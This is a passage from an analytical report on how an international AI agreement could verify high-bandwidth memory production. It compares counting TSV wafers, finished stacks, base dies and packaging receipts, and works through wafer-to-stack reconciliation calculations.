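Samsung's figures show how far capacity and use can differ. The company was processing about 150,000 DRAM wafers a month for HBM in September 2026, according to a Chosun Daily report that TrendForce relayed. TrendForce estimated Samsung's TSV capacity at 180,000. If both figures are right, a sixth of the capacity was idle, and Samsung could have processed 30,000 more wafers a month without buying a tool. TrendForce had already reported in December 2025 that Samsung's output lagged its capacity because of difficulties in meeting Nvidia's demand.

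At CXMT the gap is much wider. Reports over two years had described lines for 50,000 or 60,000 wafers a month, but *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) said on 25 November that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume yet. CXMT may have installed the tools and left them idle, used them for trials, or never installed them all. A return that gave only wafers processed would look much the same in all three cases, but the country's ability to expand would be very different.

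Companies need to declare the number of wafers they process if the agreement caps yearly production. If it is meant to guard against breakout, they need to declare their capacity, including tools they own but haven't installed. Uninstalled tools are a practical concern, since Patel and colleagues reported that CXMT had stockpiled tools.

### Fields for the TSV return

Each building that forms or exposes vias should file a monthly return with these fields. The tool list will rarely change, so the company could carry it over and mark only additions and removals.

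| Field | What the company enters |
|---|---|
| Step | Forming vias, exposing them, or both |
| Installed tools | The number of each type, the model, and the date each was ready for production |
| Tools in storage | The same details for tools not yet installed or no longer in use |
| Nameplate capacity | Wafers a month for each tool group, calculated for a named product |
| Wafers in | The number that reached the first TSV tool, by type of wafer |
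| Wafers out | The number that left the last TSV tool, by type of wafer |
| Scrap | The number lost, by step |
| Origin fab | The fab where each batch started as blank wafers |
| Destination | The building or line that received each batch |

Nameplate capacity is the number of wafers the tools could process in a month of normal running. The company has to name a product because capacity depends on which product the tools are making. Deeper vias take longer to etch, for example, so a new design with deeper vias can lower capacity even though the tools haven't changed.

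"Wafers in" also needs care at a DRAM fab, because the wafers are already inside and only move from one set of tools to another partway through production. The fab's software records the move, but there is no truck, customs form or delivery note to check that record against. An exposing line at a separate packaging plant does have delivery records.

The declaration should count wafers separately for HBM core dies, HBM base dies, other memory with TSVs, and everything else. Without this split, most of the errors below would go undetected.

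### Wafers that skip the vias, and wafers that shouldn't count

Wafers for top dies never reach the via etchers, so a TSV count leaves them out. For stacks with *n* core dies, and with the same yield on both kinds of wafer, the correction is:

DRAM wafers for HBM = TSV core wafers × *n* ÷ (*n* − 1)

A company that puts vias in 150,000 core wafers a month uses about 164,000 DRAM wafers if it makes 12-high stacks and about 171,000 if it makes 8-high stacks. The mix is already changing, so a fixed correction in the treaty text would soon be slightly wrong. Samsung and SK hynix planned to ship more 8-high HBM4 to Nvidia in the second half of 2026, according to a ZDNet report that TrendForce cited.

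Base dies cause the opposite error. They also need vias, to carry signals from the core dies above to the interposer below, but they are made on logic wafers, often at a foundry. Wang (2026), in *Samsung allocates more than half of 4nm foundry capacity to HBM4*, put the share of Samsung's 4nm foundry capacity going to base dies at 50 to 60 percent in August. Hsu adds that HBM makers tend to leave the bumping of base dies to foundries and to the companies that package accelerators. Base wafers can therefore appear in several companies' TSV or bumping records.

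A company that leaves out top-die wafers and wrongly includes base-die wafers can still report the right total. A 12-high stack has eleven core dies with vias, one top die without them, and one base die with them, so the company would still count twelve dies per stack, the correct number of DRAM dies. If the dies are about the same size and yield equally well, the wafer total will look right too. An inspector should check the types of wafer separately even when the total agrees with the DRAM fab's return.

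Some ordinary server memory also goes through the TSV tools. *Fan-out wafer-level package for memory applications* (Son, Sung and colleagues, 2023), a paper by SK hynix engineers, lists HBM and high-capacity DDR4 and DDR5 server modules as the two main uses of TSVs in memory. Makers of these server modules stack the dies to fit more memory on each module. Phone memory still used wire bonding because TSVs cost too much.

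The number of through-silicon vias (TSVs) should distinguish HBM from server memory. *SK海力士揭HBM下一代技術藍圖* (2026), an account of SK hynix's Hot Chips talk in the Taiwanese magazine 理財周刊, reports that the company's HBM4 has more than 20,000 TSVs. This is presumably the number in each die, because 20,000 spread over eleven dies would give each about 1,800, too few for the 2,048 data connections that run up the stack. A DDR5 chip in Hsu's comparison has only four data connections, so it should need far fewer vias than the American threshold of 3,000 per die.

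A total for HBM production should exclude server memory wafers. But the tools that make the vias in server memory could presumably make HBM vias after some adjustment, so an estimate of how far a country could expand HBM production should count those tools. The declaration can support both uses if the company reports all its TSV capacity and then splits the wafers by type.

Interposers, image sensors and some processors also use TSVs. These other uses matter mostly at packaging contractors, which may expose vias for many customers, so a contractor's total could be large even if none of it is for memory.

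### One wafer, two lines

When a company forms vias in one building and exposes them in another, it can truthfully report the same wafer for both, so adding the two returns counts that wafer twice. The total should include the wafer only at the forming line, just as a wafer that passes through two fabs should be counted only at the first. The exposing line's figure should serve as a check.

Adding capacities is just as misleading. If a company can form vias in 40,000 wafers a month and expose them in 30,000, it can complete 30,000, not 70,000. But exposing capacity may be easy to raise. Packaging contractors such as Amkor already accept wafers with blind vias and expose them, so a company short of carrier bonders might be able to use theirs. It could hardly hire another company to etch vias halfway through its own DRAM process. Forming capacity is therefore the safer limit for estimating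 breakout, even when exposing capacity is lower.

Press reports add to the confusion by giving the capacity of packaging plants in wafers. 권 (2026), in *"AI 불확실 우려에도 수요 견고"…SK하이닉스, HBM4 생산능력 더 키운다*, reported on 15 November that SK hynix was likely to expand HBM4 production at P&T6 in Cheongju. A source said the plant, if fully used, could make at least 20,000 more HBM wafers a month. But SK hynix was mainly discussing orders for bonding, dicing and inspection tools, none of which forms a via, so the 20,000 is probably the number of extra wafers that P&T6 could turn into stacks.

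Those wafers have to come from a DRAM fab such as M15X, which TrendForce expected to start at about 10,000 wafers a month and grow severalfold during 2026. As with the Indiana plant, adding the two capacities would count some wafers twice. P&T6 could also be misclassified, because it used to be a chip fab called M8 and older lists may still show it as one.

### How hybrid bonding would change the tools

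Hybrid bonding would keep the vias but remove the bumps between dies. Bumping tools could then be dropped from the list, but the plant would need finer polishing equipment and different bonders. In Hsu's 2025 roadmap, all three big makers use hybrid bonding for HBM5 stacks of more than 20 layers.

The capacity of the remaining tools would also change. According to 理財周刊, SK hynix says hybrid bonding would let it make core dies about 24 percent thicker than its present method allows and place vias less than 18 microns apart. Patel and colleagues give a spacing of around 40 microns for current HBM. Thicker dies need deeper holes, and if etching time rose in proportion to depth, each etcher would process about a fifth fewer wafers. A line's nameplate capacity could fall by that much with every tool still in place.

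An inspector may meet this problem first in China. XMC, which makes HBM wafers for Huawei, set out to develop HBM packaging with hybrid bonding and bought equipment for about 3,000 wafers a month, according to Tom's Hardware. Looking for bumping tools would be a poor way to find such a line. Hybrid bonders would be better evidence, but not proof, because XMC's parent, YMTC, has its own bonding technology and mainly makes flash memory. Via etchers and carrier bonders are more reliable signs, since the dies would still need vias and the plant would still have to thin them.

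### When to count here

A TSV count separates HBM from other memory much better than a count of all DRAM wafers does. TrendForce expected HBM to take 22 percent of DRAM wafers at the three largest makers by the end of 2026, according to Silicon Almanac's *HBM in two pages*. A ceiling on HBM based on all their wafers would therefore be about four and a half times the real figure. By comparison, Samsung's TSV capacity of 180,000 is only 1.2 times the 150,000 wafers it was reportedly processing. The TSV count is also available months before the stacks are finished.

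The through-silicon-via (TSV) stage is the best one for judging how fast a country could expand its production of high-bandwidth memory, because tool orders give some warning of new capacity. In November 2026, SK hynix was negotiating for packaging tools that it wanted to install in the first half of 2027, with some due by March. TSV tools should also take months to order and install.

Still, the number of tools doesn't measure how well a company can use them. In March 2024 TrendForce forecast that Micron's HBM capacity that year would be about 20,000 wafers a month, around half of what the industry had expected. Asia Business Daily's *Lack of Essential TSV Process Experience for 5th Gen HBM Production* attributed the shortfall mainly to Micron's inexperience with TSVs. A year later Micron was making at least twice that many wafers a month, so inexperience may hold a company back for less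 time than a treaty would last.

The main weakness of counting here is that wafers with vias may produce few working stacks, and the yield can change quickly. According to TrendForce, Samsung's HBM4 yield rose from around 60 percent to nearly 80 percent in six months. Samsung would then get about a third more HBM4 from the same number of wafers, but the capacity it declares at its TSV lines would not change.

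Yields also differ between companies. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) relayed a Reuters report in October that CXMT planned to begin limited production of HBM3E within two months, although only 20 to 30 percent of its chips worked. SK hynix's yield was around 70 percent. If CXMT did process 60,000 wafers a month at that lower yield, it would get about as many working chips as SK hynix gets from 17,000–26,000 wafers, assuming the same number of chips on each wafer.

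## Counting finished stacks

An inspector who counts finished stacks doesn't need to know any company's yield, because the count already excludes failed stacks. This matters most for tall stacks. In July 2026 TrendForce reported industry estimates that yields fall by 10 to 20 percentage points from 8-high to 12-high HBM, and to around 40 to 60 percent for 16-high. Two plants could use the same number of core dies and ship very different numbers of stacks.

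A finished stack is also the first memory product in the chain that can only be HBM. A DRAM wafer might be for phones, and a wafer with TSVs might be for server modules. A base die is used only in HBM, but it isn't memory on its own.

A treaty could count a stack as produced on the day it passes its final test, which would give the count a clear starting point. *The Era of High Bandwidth Memory*, a 2016 SK hynix presentation by Tran, describes how the plant stresses the stacks, tests them hot and cold, and checks their speed. The tests cover the memory cells, the logic in the base die and the connections through the vias. The plant would report stacks still waiting for the final test on a separate line for unfinished stock, so it couldn't hide them by delaying the test past the end of the year.

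### The serial number inside each stack

HBM makers already have a way to give every stack an electronic serial number. JEDEC's HBM2-era standard, JESD235A, requires a register called DEVICE_ID. It contains codes for the maker and manufacturing location, the year and week of manufacture, and a 34-bit serial number, which allows about 17 billion different values.

Engineers read the register through a test port defined by the IEEE 1500 standard. According to Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, HBM had this port from its first generation through HBM3. The port still works after a stack is mounted beside a processor, since Tran describes engineers using it to test and repair mounted stacks. In principle, an accelerator's maker could read the serial numbers of all eight stacks in a package, and an inspector could compare them with the stacking plant's list.

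The register has some gaps. Each maker chooses its own location codes, so inspectors would need a key, and they would have to ask whether the location and week refer to the DRAM fab or the stacking plant. JESD235A assigns maker codes only to Samsung, SK hynix and Micron, so a Chinese maker would need a new one. The stack-height entry is a single bit that separates 8-high stacks from shorter ones, so it can't describe a 12-high stack. The register's layout may be different in the HBM4 standard, and the treaty's technical annex should use the HBM4 version for new stacks.

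A plant can also mark the outside of a device. SEMI's T19 standard covers identification marks on anything from a bare die to a packaged part, and its T23 standard covers both electronic identifiers and printed two-dimensional codes. Printed codes make it easy to check a tray of stacks at the factory door, but a lid or cooler may cover them after mounting.

A third SEMI standard, E142, describes how a factory can record which parts went into a finished device. Huntley explains in *Traceability and Security across the Supply Chain* that such a record can link a shipped device to the materials from suppliers. For HBM, the record could connect a stack to the wafers its core dies came from. It is unclear whether the HBM makers use E142, though they presumably keep similar records to trace the causes of failures.

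Passing this information between companies is harder. SEMI acknowledges that companies' unwillingness to share device data has hindered tracing in the past. Huntley writes that SEMI began developing a standard for recording who has held each device, then decided to build agreement in the industry first. A treaty would probably have to require memory makers to send serial numbers with their stacks, because they may not already do so.

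### What to record for each stack

The stacking plant should keep one record per stack and file monthly totals by type and destination. Inspectors can then ask for the records behind any total.

| Field | What the plant enters |
|---|---|
| Identifier | The maker's code and the serial number in the stack's register |
| Generation | HBM3E, HBM4 and so on, with the rated bandwidth |
| Layers | The number of core dies that hold data |
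| Capacity | Gigabytes that work |
| Base die | The design, and the foundry or fab that made it |
| Test result | Passed, passed at a lower grade, or failed |
| Dates | The day of the final test and the day of dispatch |
| Destination | The building that received the stack |

The layers field is the hardest to check by eye. HBM4 stacks are nominally 775 microns thick whether they have 12 or 16 layers, according to TrendForce's *Breaking the Memory Wall* (2025). Micron also built its older 4-high and 8-high HBM2E stacks to the same height by changing the thickness of the top die.

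Laboratories can count the layers in a sample stack. TechInsights has taken apart a Samsung 12-high stack from an AMD accelerator (*Samsung 12Hi HBM from AMD MI350X Interconnect and Packaging Analysis*, 2025). For its *Samsung K4C6E1K6MB 3rd Gen. 16Gb HBM2E DRAM Memory Floorplan Analysis*, it X-rayed the memory and cut through it to photograph the inside. Cutting destroys the stack, so inspectors could check only a few stacks this way.

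Even then, the laboratory has to count only the dies that hold data. TrendForce describes HBM with a dummy die on top, which brings the stack to the required height, protects it and helps remove heat. A 12-high stack of this kind would contain fourteen pieces of silicon, because it has a base die and a dummy die as well as the twelve memory dies.

The test result needs more than "pass" or "fail" because a faulty stack may still be useful. A stack has eight channels, the separate paths by which the processor reads and writes data, and JEDEC's register has a bit for each one to show whether it works. A stack with one dead channel could presumably still provide most of its capacity and speed. A government short of memory might use such a stack, even though an AI company with plenty of money would reject it. The plant should therefore keep failed stacks in its inventory records until it destroys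 them.

### Stacks, gigabytes or bandwidth

The same number of stacks can hold very different amounts of memory. The HBM3 standard alone allows from 4 to 64 gigabytes per stack, although JEDEC left the tallest versions for a later extension (Tom's Hardware's *HBM3 Spec Reaches 819 GBps of Bandwidth and 64GB of Capacity*). The largest stacks have also grown with each generation, from 16 gigabytes for HBM2E to 24 for HBM3 and 36 for HBM3E (Tom's Hardware's *TSMC and SK Hynix team up for HBM4 co-production*).

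The alternatives to counting stacks are adding up their gigabytes or their bandwidth. The table compares all three units for a plant with 4.8 million good core dies, ignoring losses in stacking. The first three rows use 24-gigabit dies and HBM4's standard bandwidth of 2,048 gigabytes per second. The last row uses the HBM4E design that SK hynix showed in June 2026, which holds 48 gigabytes in 12 layers and carries 4 terabytes per second (Mujtaba, 2026, in *SK Hynix Previews HBM4E Memory at Computex*). Its capacity works out to 32 gigabits per die.

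| What the plant builds | Stacks | Gigabytes | Total bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-high HBM4 | 600,000 | 14.4 million | 1.23 million |
| 12-high HBM4 | 400,000 | 14.4 million | 0.82 million |
| 16-high HBM4 | 300,000 | 14.4 million | 0.61 million |
| 12-high HBM4E | 400,000 | 19.2 million | 1.60 million |

Gigabytes are the most stable unit when only the number of layers per stack changes. A plant that switches from 8-high to 16-high stacks can ship the same amount of memory in half as many stacks. Total bandwidth also halves, because a 16-high stack has no more data connections than an 8-high one.

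When the plant moves from 12-high HBM4 to 12-high HBM4E, the stack count stays the same, the gigabytes rise by a third, and the bandwidth almost doubles. Of the three, bandwidth is the closest measure of usefulness for AI, because memory speed limits most of the work of running language models. A cap in gigabytes would let a country nearly double its memory speed while its declared output rose by only a third.

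The trouble with bandwidth is that it depends on how fast someone runs the stack:

bandwidth in gigabytes per second = data connections × gigabits per second on each connection ÷ 8

An HBM4 stack has 2,048 connections, so at 8 gigabits per second each it carries 2,048 gigabytes per second. Micron advertises more than 11 gigabits per second per connection, which gives over 2,800 gigabytes per second. Digital Today reports up to 3,300 for Samsung's HBM4. Figures for HBM3E also vary. Siemens (2026) gives 1,200 to 1,330 gigabytes per second, while SK hynix slides photographed by ServeTheHome give 1,024.

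Capacity in gigabytes is a better basis for a legal limit than bandwidth. Under a bandwidth cap, a company could rate its stacks at the minimum speed and let its customers run them faster. Hiding a third of a stack's capacity would be much harder, because the customer's processor has to be able to use that capacity. The declaration should still list stacks by generation, layers and capacity, so that an analyst can calculate the bandwidth and notice when a new generation makes the limit too generous.

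### Seven million of what?

An imprecise unit can make a production estimate very misleading, as one estimate for China shows. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026), a commentary published in February, includes a guess that Chinese companies could make about 7 million HBM "dies" in 2026, enough for about 600,000 AI chips. The chip figure assumes eight stacks per chip and that 70 percent of the packaged chips would work.

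The calculation is simple once the number of stacks is known:

working accelerators = stacks ÷ 8 × 0.7

| What "7 million dies" could mean | Stacks | Working accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Finished stacks | 7,000,000 | About 610,000 |
| Core dies, in 8-high stacks | 875,000 | About 77,000 |
| Core dies and base dies, in 8-high stacks | About 778,000 | About 68,000 |
| Core dies, in 12-high stacks | About 583,000 | About 51,000 |

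Only the first row gives the published figure, so "dies" must mean stacks. But the same commentary defines a die as a single piece of silicon circuitry, and a reader who applied that definition would conclude that China could make an eighth as many accelerators. The commentary also calls Samsung's stacks both "chips" and "stacks".

The word "yield" causes a similar problem. The 70 percent applies to packaged AI chips, and someone who mistook it for the stacking plant's yield would subtract the failures too early. AI Frontiers also doesn't always apply it. It estimates that 13 million stockpiled Samsung stacks are enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's accelerators, which is 13 million divided by eight. Applying the 70 percent yield would lower the estimate to about 1.1 million.

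AI Frontiers calls its production estimate highly uncertain, and 7 million stacks now looks far too high, because Downing reported in late November that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume. A government that made the same mistake with its units could file a declaration that was wrong by a factor of eight without meaning to deceive. The form should use "stack", "core die" and "base die" as separate headings and avoid the word "chip".

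### Base dies as a second count

Every stack has exactly one base die, whatever its height, so the number of stacks can be checked against the number of base dies. The check is strongest when the base dies come from a different company than the stacks. For HBM4 that is true only of SK hynix, which made its own base dies through HBM3E and then switched to TSMC's 12-nanometre process, according to TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Weighs Intel for HBM4E Base Dies* (2026).

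| Company | HBM4 base dies | Reported plans for HBM4E | Outside company that could confirm HBM4 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | TSMC | TSMC, perhaps also Intel | TSMC |
| Samsung | Samsung's foundry | Samsung's foundry, with TSMC for a custom Nvidia version | None |
| Micron | Micron | TSMC | None |

For SK hynix, TSMC's shipments would give inspectors a figure from another company in another place, with its own invoices and export papers. The two figures won't match exactly, but they should satisfy this equation:

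good base dies received = stacks that passed + stacks that failed + base dies scrapped + increase in stock

The stock of base dies includes those in unfinished stacks. Suppose SK hynix received 1,000,000 good base dies in a quarter. It declared 700,000 stacks that passed, 200,000 that failed and 10,000 base dies scrapped before stacking, so its stock should have grown by 90,000. If the stock grew by only 20,000, inspectors should ask about the other 70,000, which would be enough for 8,750 accelerators with eight stacks each.

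TSMC would need to report good dies as well as wafers. SK hynix's HBM4 measures 12.8 by 11 millimetres, and the base die has to be about as large because the plant cuts through the base wafer to separate the stacks. A 300-millimetre wafer has room for roughly 440 base dies. If 1,000 base wafers were unaccounted for, they could therefore be used in up to 440,000 undeclared stacks, while 1,000 DRAM wafers would be enough for perhaps a twelfth as many.

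Companies could stockpile base dies to blur the comparison, but this would be expensive. TrendForce relays an estimate by the Korean newspaper Herald Business that a TSMC base die for HBM4 may cost three to four times as much as one of SK hynix's core dies.

An inspector shouldn't use a foundry's capacity in place of its shipments, because that can overestimate the number of stacks, as it would have for Samsung in 2026. In March the company reportedly planned to use more than half of its Pyeongtaek foundry capacity of 30,000 wafers a month for HBM4 base dies (TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Allocates 50%+ of Pyeongtaek Foundry Capacity to HBM4 Base Die* (2026)). If base and core dies were equally large and yielded equally well, 15,000 base wafers would supply enough base dies for 180,000 DRAM wafers in 12-high stacks. But in September Samsung was reportedly processing only about 150,000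 DRAM wafers a month for all its HBM, including HBM3E, which doesn't use these base dies. The company may have planned for growth, expected many defects or built up stock.

This check will become more useful as production moves to newer memory. *Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron face HBM4 race* (Wang, 2026) reported that the market would probably shift from HBM3E to HBM4 in the second half of 2026. Micron has confirmed that TSMC will make its HBM4E base dies (Hsiao, 2026, *Samsung reportedly taps TSMC for custom HBM base dies*).

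Samsung's plans are less certain. In mid-September, *삼성도 TSMC와 손잡나…‘맞춤형 HBM’이 허문 반도체 경계* (권, 2026) reported that Samsung was keeping TSMC as an option but had no firm contract. A month later, Samsung had reportedly agreed to use TSMC's 3-nanometre process for Nvidia's custom HBM4E (Shaik, 2026, *Samsung may use rival TSMC for Nvidia's custom HBM4E base dies*). When asked about reports that it might also use Intel, SK hynix said some of them were untrue.

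With more foundries involved, inspectors would have more independent figures but also more returns to collect, and missing one foundry would make the base-die total too low. Custom designs could also make it harder to trace where base dies go. According to 권, Nvidia's version, NVHBM, moves the circuits that control the memory from the processor into a base die designed for Nvidia's products. If Nvidia bought these base dies itself and had TSMC send them to Samsung, TSMC's sales records would list Nvidia as the customer. The foundry's return should therefore name the plant that received the base dies as well as the company that paid for them.

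### Receipts at the packaging plants

The plants that mount stacks beside processors can provide another count. A packaging plant has its own reasons to count carefully, because HBM is expensive and the plant often handles stacks that belong to a customer. For each type of stack, its return should satisfy:

stock at the start + stacks received = stacks mounted + stacks returned + stacks scrapped before mounting + stock at the end

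The stacks received should match those the stacking plants sent, except for any still in transit at the end of the month. With serial numbers, inspectors can match individual stacks and don't have to settle which month a shipment arrived in.

The number of working accelerators is a much worse guide to the number of stacks. Cadence points out that nobody can replace faulty HBM once it is beside the processor, so one bad stack can make the whole package useless. If each stack has a 99 percent chance of surviving assembly, the chance that all eight in a package survive is 0.99 to the eighth power, or about 92 percent. A plant that mounts 800,000 stacks in 100,000 packages would then get about 92,000 working accelerators. Multiplying by eight gives 736,000 stacks, so the other 64,000 would be unaccounted for.

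Most of the stacks in the failed packages probably still work. Only about 8,000 of the 800,000 stacks were faulty, but each caused the failure of a package that held seven others. Buyers in China have reportedly removed HBM from finished packages and reused it, so a failed package shouldn't leave the count just because its processor is useless. The packaging plant should list the serial numbers of the stacks in each failed package and record when it destroyed them.

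Some of these losses are avoidable. Tran describes features that let engineers replace faulty memory cells with spare ones and route data around a broken connection after assembly. The losses also depend on the packaging method. At Hot Chips 2026, SK hynix compared the stress on stacks in several methods, including TSMC's CoWoS and Intel's EMIB. A treaty shouldn't set a single loss allowance for every plant. Comparing each plant with its own earlier results and asking about sudden changes would be better.

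### What speaks for counting stacks

Stacks are the best unit for following HBM into AI chips. An inspector can compare the stacking plant's count with the number of stacks the packaging plant received and, for SK hynix's HBM4, with the number of base dies TSMC supplied. Stacking is the only stage where both a supplier and a customer can confirm the count.

A stack count also rises when a company's yield improves, as Samsung's did for HBM4, even if its wafer starts and TSV capacity stay the same.

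### What a stack count misses

A count of finished stacks comes late because an HBM wafer takes months to become a stack. By the time a large expansion showed in the figures, wafers for several more months of production would already be in the fab.

Counting finished stacks also misses any memory that isn't yet in one. A plant could have 2.4 million tested core dies in storage, enough for up to 200,000 12-high stacks if it had the base dies, and none of them would be counted. Thinned wafers on carriers wouldn't be counted either. The stacking plant should therefore declare its stocks of wafers, loose core dies, base dies and unfinished stacks at the end of each month.

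Finished stacks are also small enough to carry away, unlike the DRAM wafers or the fab that made them. A thousand of SK hynix's HBM4 stacks, without their trays, take up about 110 cubic centimetres, less than a coffee mug, and would supply 125 accelerators.

Finally, inspectors can learn little from a stack count about how far production could rise. A plant that ships 300,000 stacks a month may be using all its bonders or only half of them, and it may be short of core dies, base dies or orders. To tell these cases apart, inspectors would also need to know how many hours the bonders ran.

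## Reconciling wafers, dies and stacks: a worked example

A checker can test whether a stacking plant declared everything it made by comparing its return with those from the DRAM fab and the TSV line, because every stack began on wafers that those sites handled. The plant's return alone isn't enough. One calculation checks that each site's own figures balance, which they should do almost exactly. Another estimates how many stacks the wafers should have produced, and is much rougher because it depends on yields.

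### One balance for every step

The equations given earlier for the DRAM fab and the packaging plant are versions of a single balance, which every site should satisfy for each kind of object it handles:

opening stock + receipts = shipments + scrap + closing stock

| Step | Object | Receipts | Shipments |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRAM fab, including TSV forming | Wafer | Blank wafers started | Finished wafers sent on |
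| TSV exposing line | Wafer | Wafers from the fab | Thinned wafers sent to dicing |
| Dicing | Good core die | Good dies on the wafers diced | Dies sent to bonding |
| Bonding and final test | Stack | Stacks begun | Stacks that passed |

The equation works for any month, however long production takes, because unfinished work counts as stock. Each month's opening stock should equal the previous month's closing stock.

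Inspectors can check some of these terms more easily than others. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists several verification methods for AI chips. One requires firms to document every transfer and storage of components, which would cover receipts and shipments. Another is physical inspection, including inventory audits, which would cover closing stock. Scrap is the hardest term to verify because the plant may already have destroyed it.

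The object itself changes at dicing and again at bonding. A site could lose or divert dies at either point and still file figures that balance on each side of it. The checker therefore needs two further equations to link the balances:

good dies received = good dies that the wafer test found on the wafers diced

core dies sent to bonding = layers × stacks begun

Neither link requires an assumption about yield, because each uses figures the company already records. If it makes stacks of several heights, the checker applies the second link to each height and adds the results.

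### Converting wafers to stacks

If the checker has only a wafer total and a stack total, the conversion is:

stacks per wafer = dies per wafer × die yield ÷ layers × bonding yield

Die yield is the share of dies that pass the wafer test. Bonding yield is the share of stacks started that pass the final test, so it also accounts for losses from dies the plant damaged while thinning or dicing the wafer. "Layers" means core dies only.

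The formula divides by the number of layers because the plant bonds only dies that have passed the wafer test. If it bonded whole wafers, it would have to use the bad dies too. For that case, *Adaptive 3D-IC TSV Fault Tolerance Structure Generation* (2018) multiplies the die yields of all the layers. With a die yield of 70 percent, all twelve dies would work in only 1.4 percent of stacks (0.7 to the 12th power), even with perfect bonding. A maker that switched to bonding whole wafers would need much better dies or a way to repair them, and the checker would need a different formula.

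Bonding yield also compounds. If every bond has the same chance of success, then:

bonding yield = yield per bond, raised to the power of the number of bonds

A 12-high stack has twelve bonds, because the lowest core die has to be joined to the base die. At 99 percent per bond, the bonding yield is 0.99 to the 12th power, or 88.6 percent. Patel and colleagues give 87 percent for the same case, which is a slip. They count one fewer bond than there are layers, including the base die, and their 92 percent for an 8-high stack follows that rule. A yield of 87 percent would require fourteen bonds. For a plant that starts 3.7 million stacks a month, the difference is about 60,000 stacks.

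A yield of 99 percent per bond is already demanding. *CATCH* (2025), a cost model for products built from several chips, splits assembly yield into the chances that each joint works, that each die is aligned and, for hybrid bonding, that no particle interferes. If an SK hynix HBM4 die needed one joint for each of its 20,000 or more TSVs and had no spares, a 99 percent yield per layer would allow at most about one joint in two million to fail.

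### The sum for 100,000 wafers

The example uses SK hynix's 12-high HBM3 stack, which has twelve 16-gigabit core dies on a base die and holds 24 gigabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Hynix Samples 24GB HBM3 Modules*. Each core die has a calculated area of 100 square millimetres, derived earlier from its density.

A 300-millimetre wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres, but the dies at its edge are incomplete. A common approximation allows for them, where *d* is the wafer's diameter and *A* is the area of a die:

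dies per wafer = π*d*² ÷ 4*A* − π*d* ÷ √(2*A*)

For this die, that is 707 − 67, or 640. The 70 percent die yield and the 99 percent yield per bond are assumptions. The 100,000 wafers include those for top dies, and the example does not account for wafers that break.

| Stage | Calculation | Result for the month |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers | | 100,000 |
| Dies | 100,000 × 640 | 64 million |
| Good dies | 64 million × 0.70 | 44.8 million |
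| Stacks begun | 44.8 million ÷ 12 | 3.73 million |
| Stacks that pass | 3.73 million × 0.886 | 3.31 million |

Each wafer therefore yields about 33 stacks, and the month's 3.3 million stacks are enough for about 410,000 accelerators with eight stacks each. The 424,000 failed stacks contain about 5 million core dies that had passed the wafer test.

The number of layers matters as much as the yields. TechInsights found the same kind of 16-gigabit die in the 16-gigabyte stacks of Nvidia's Grace Hopper, so those stacks must have eight DRAM layers. On the same assumptions, a wafer would be enough for 52 of these stacks.

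An outside estimate supports the middle of the range. According to Silicon Almanac, TrendForce expects HBM to take 22 percent of DRAM wafers but provide only 9 percent of DRAM bits. An average wafer of other DRAM would then carry about 2.9 times as many bits as an HBM wafer. The example gives nearly the same ratio. Its 33 stacks hold about 790 gigabytes, while a wafer of SK hynix's 16-gigabit DDR5 dies holds about 2,250 gigabytes at an assumed yield of 90 percent. This agreement must be partly luck, since much of the HBM made in 2026 uses newer dies than HBM3.

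### How far the yields move the result

Modest changes in the two assumptions shift the total a long way.

| Case | Die yield | Yield per bond | Stacks per wafer | Stacks a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | 98% | 25 | 2.5 million |
| Middle | 70% | 99% | 33 | 3.3 million |
| High | 80% | 99.5% | 40 | 4.0 million |

The gap between the low and high cases is 1.5 million stacks a month, enough for about 190,000 accelerators. A company that reached the high case could declare 2.5 million stacks, divert the rest and blame poor yields, and its wafer count would be consistent with that explanation.

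A wafer count still limits how many stacks can be made. Even with no failures, a wafer's 640 dies make only 53 stacks, so 100,000 wafers can't produce more than 5.3 million. A country that declared more must have left out some wafers or used old stock.

If the company declares the 44.8 million dies that passed the wafer test, the checker no longer has to guess the die yield. Only the bonding yield is still uncertain, and the plausible output runs from 2.9 million to 3.5 million stacks. This narrows the range from 1.5 million stacks to under 600,000.

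### The same sum for HBM4

An HBM4 core die holds 24 gigabits, and its area has to be worked out indirectly. According to ServeTheHome, Micron showed a package at Hot Chips 2026 with eight 12-high HBM4 stacks and over 12,000 square millimetres of silicon. The stacks contain 104 dies, including base dies. If the 12,000 figure covers only memory, each die averages about 115 square millimetres. If it also covers the processors, the average is closer to 104 square millimetres, because TrendForce's *Micron Warns AI Memory Wall Worsens* (2026) puts memory at roughly 90 percent of the package's silicon. SK hynix's finished HBM4 stack covers 141 square millimetres, which sets an upper limit for the area of that company's core dies.

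| Assumed core die area | Dies per wafer | Stacks per wafer | Stacks from 100,000 wafers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 104 mm² | 615 | 32 | 3.2 million |
| 115 mm² | 550 | 28 | 2.8 million |
| 141 mm² | 440 | 23 | 2.3 million |

These figures assume the middle-case yields. If the HBM4 die measures 115 square millimetres, a fab that moved from HBM3 to HBM4 would make 14 percent fewer stacks but 29 percent more gigabytes, because each stack holds 36 gigabytes instead of 24. A checker who applied the HBM3 figure of 33 stacks per wafer to this fab would wrongly report about 460,000 stacks a month as missing. The fab's return should include the die area of each product, which the company knows exactly.

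The HBM4 figure also gives a reasonable result for the whole industry. TrendForce's *HBM4 Raises the Bar on Manufacturing Complexity* (2025) forecast total HBM shipments of more than 30 billion gigabits in 2026. If all of it were in 36-gigabyte stacks, that would be about 104 million stacks, or 8.7 million a month, which would take roughly 300,000 wafers a month at 28 stacks per wafer. The capacity estimates for SK hynix, Samsung and Micron in September 2026 totaled between 400,000 and 500,000 wafers a month, if Micron's is the 100,000 that 권 reported for the end of the year. The figures are compatible, because capacity should be higher than average use over a year in which all three were expanding, though the forecast dates from May 2025.

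### What the published yields add

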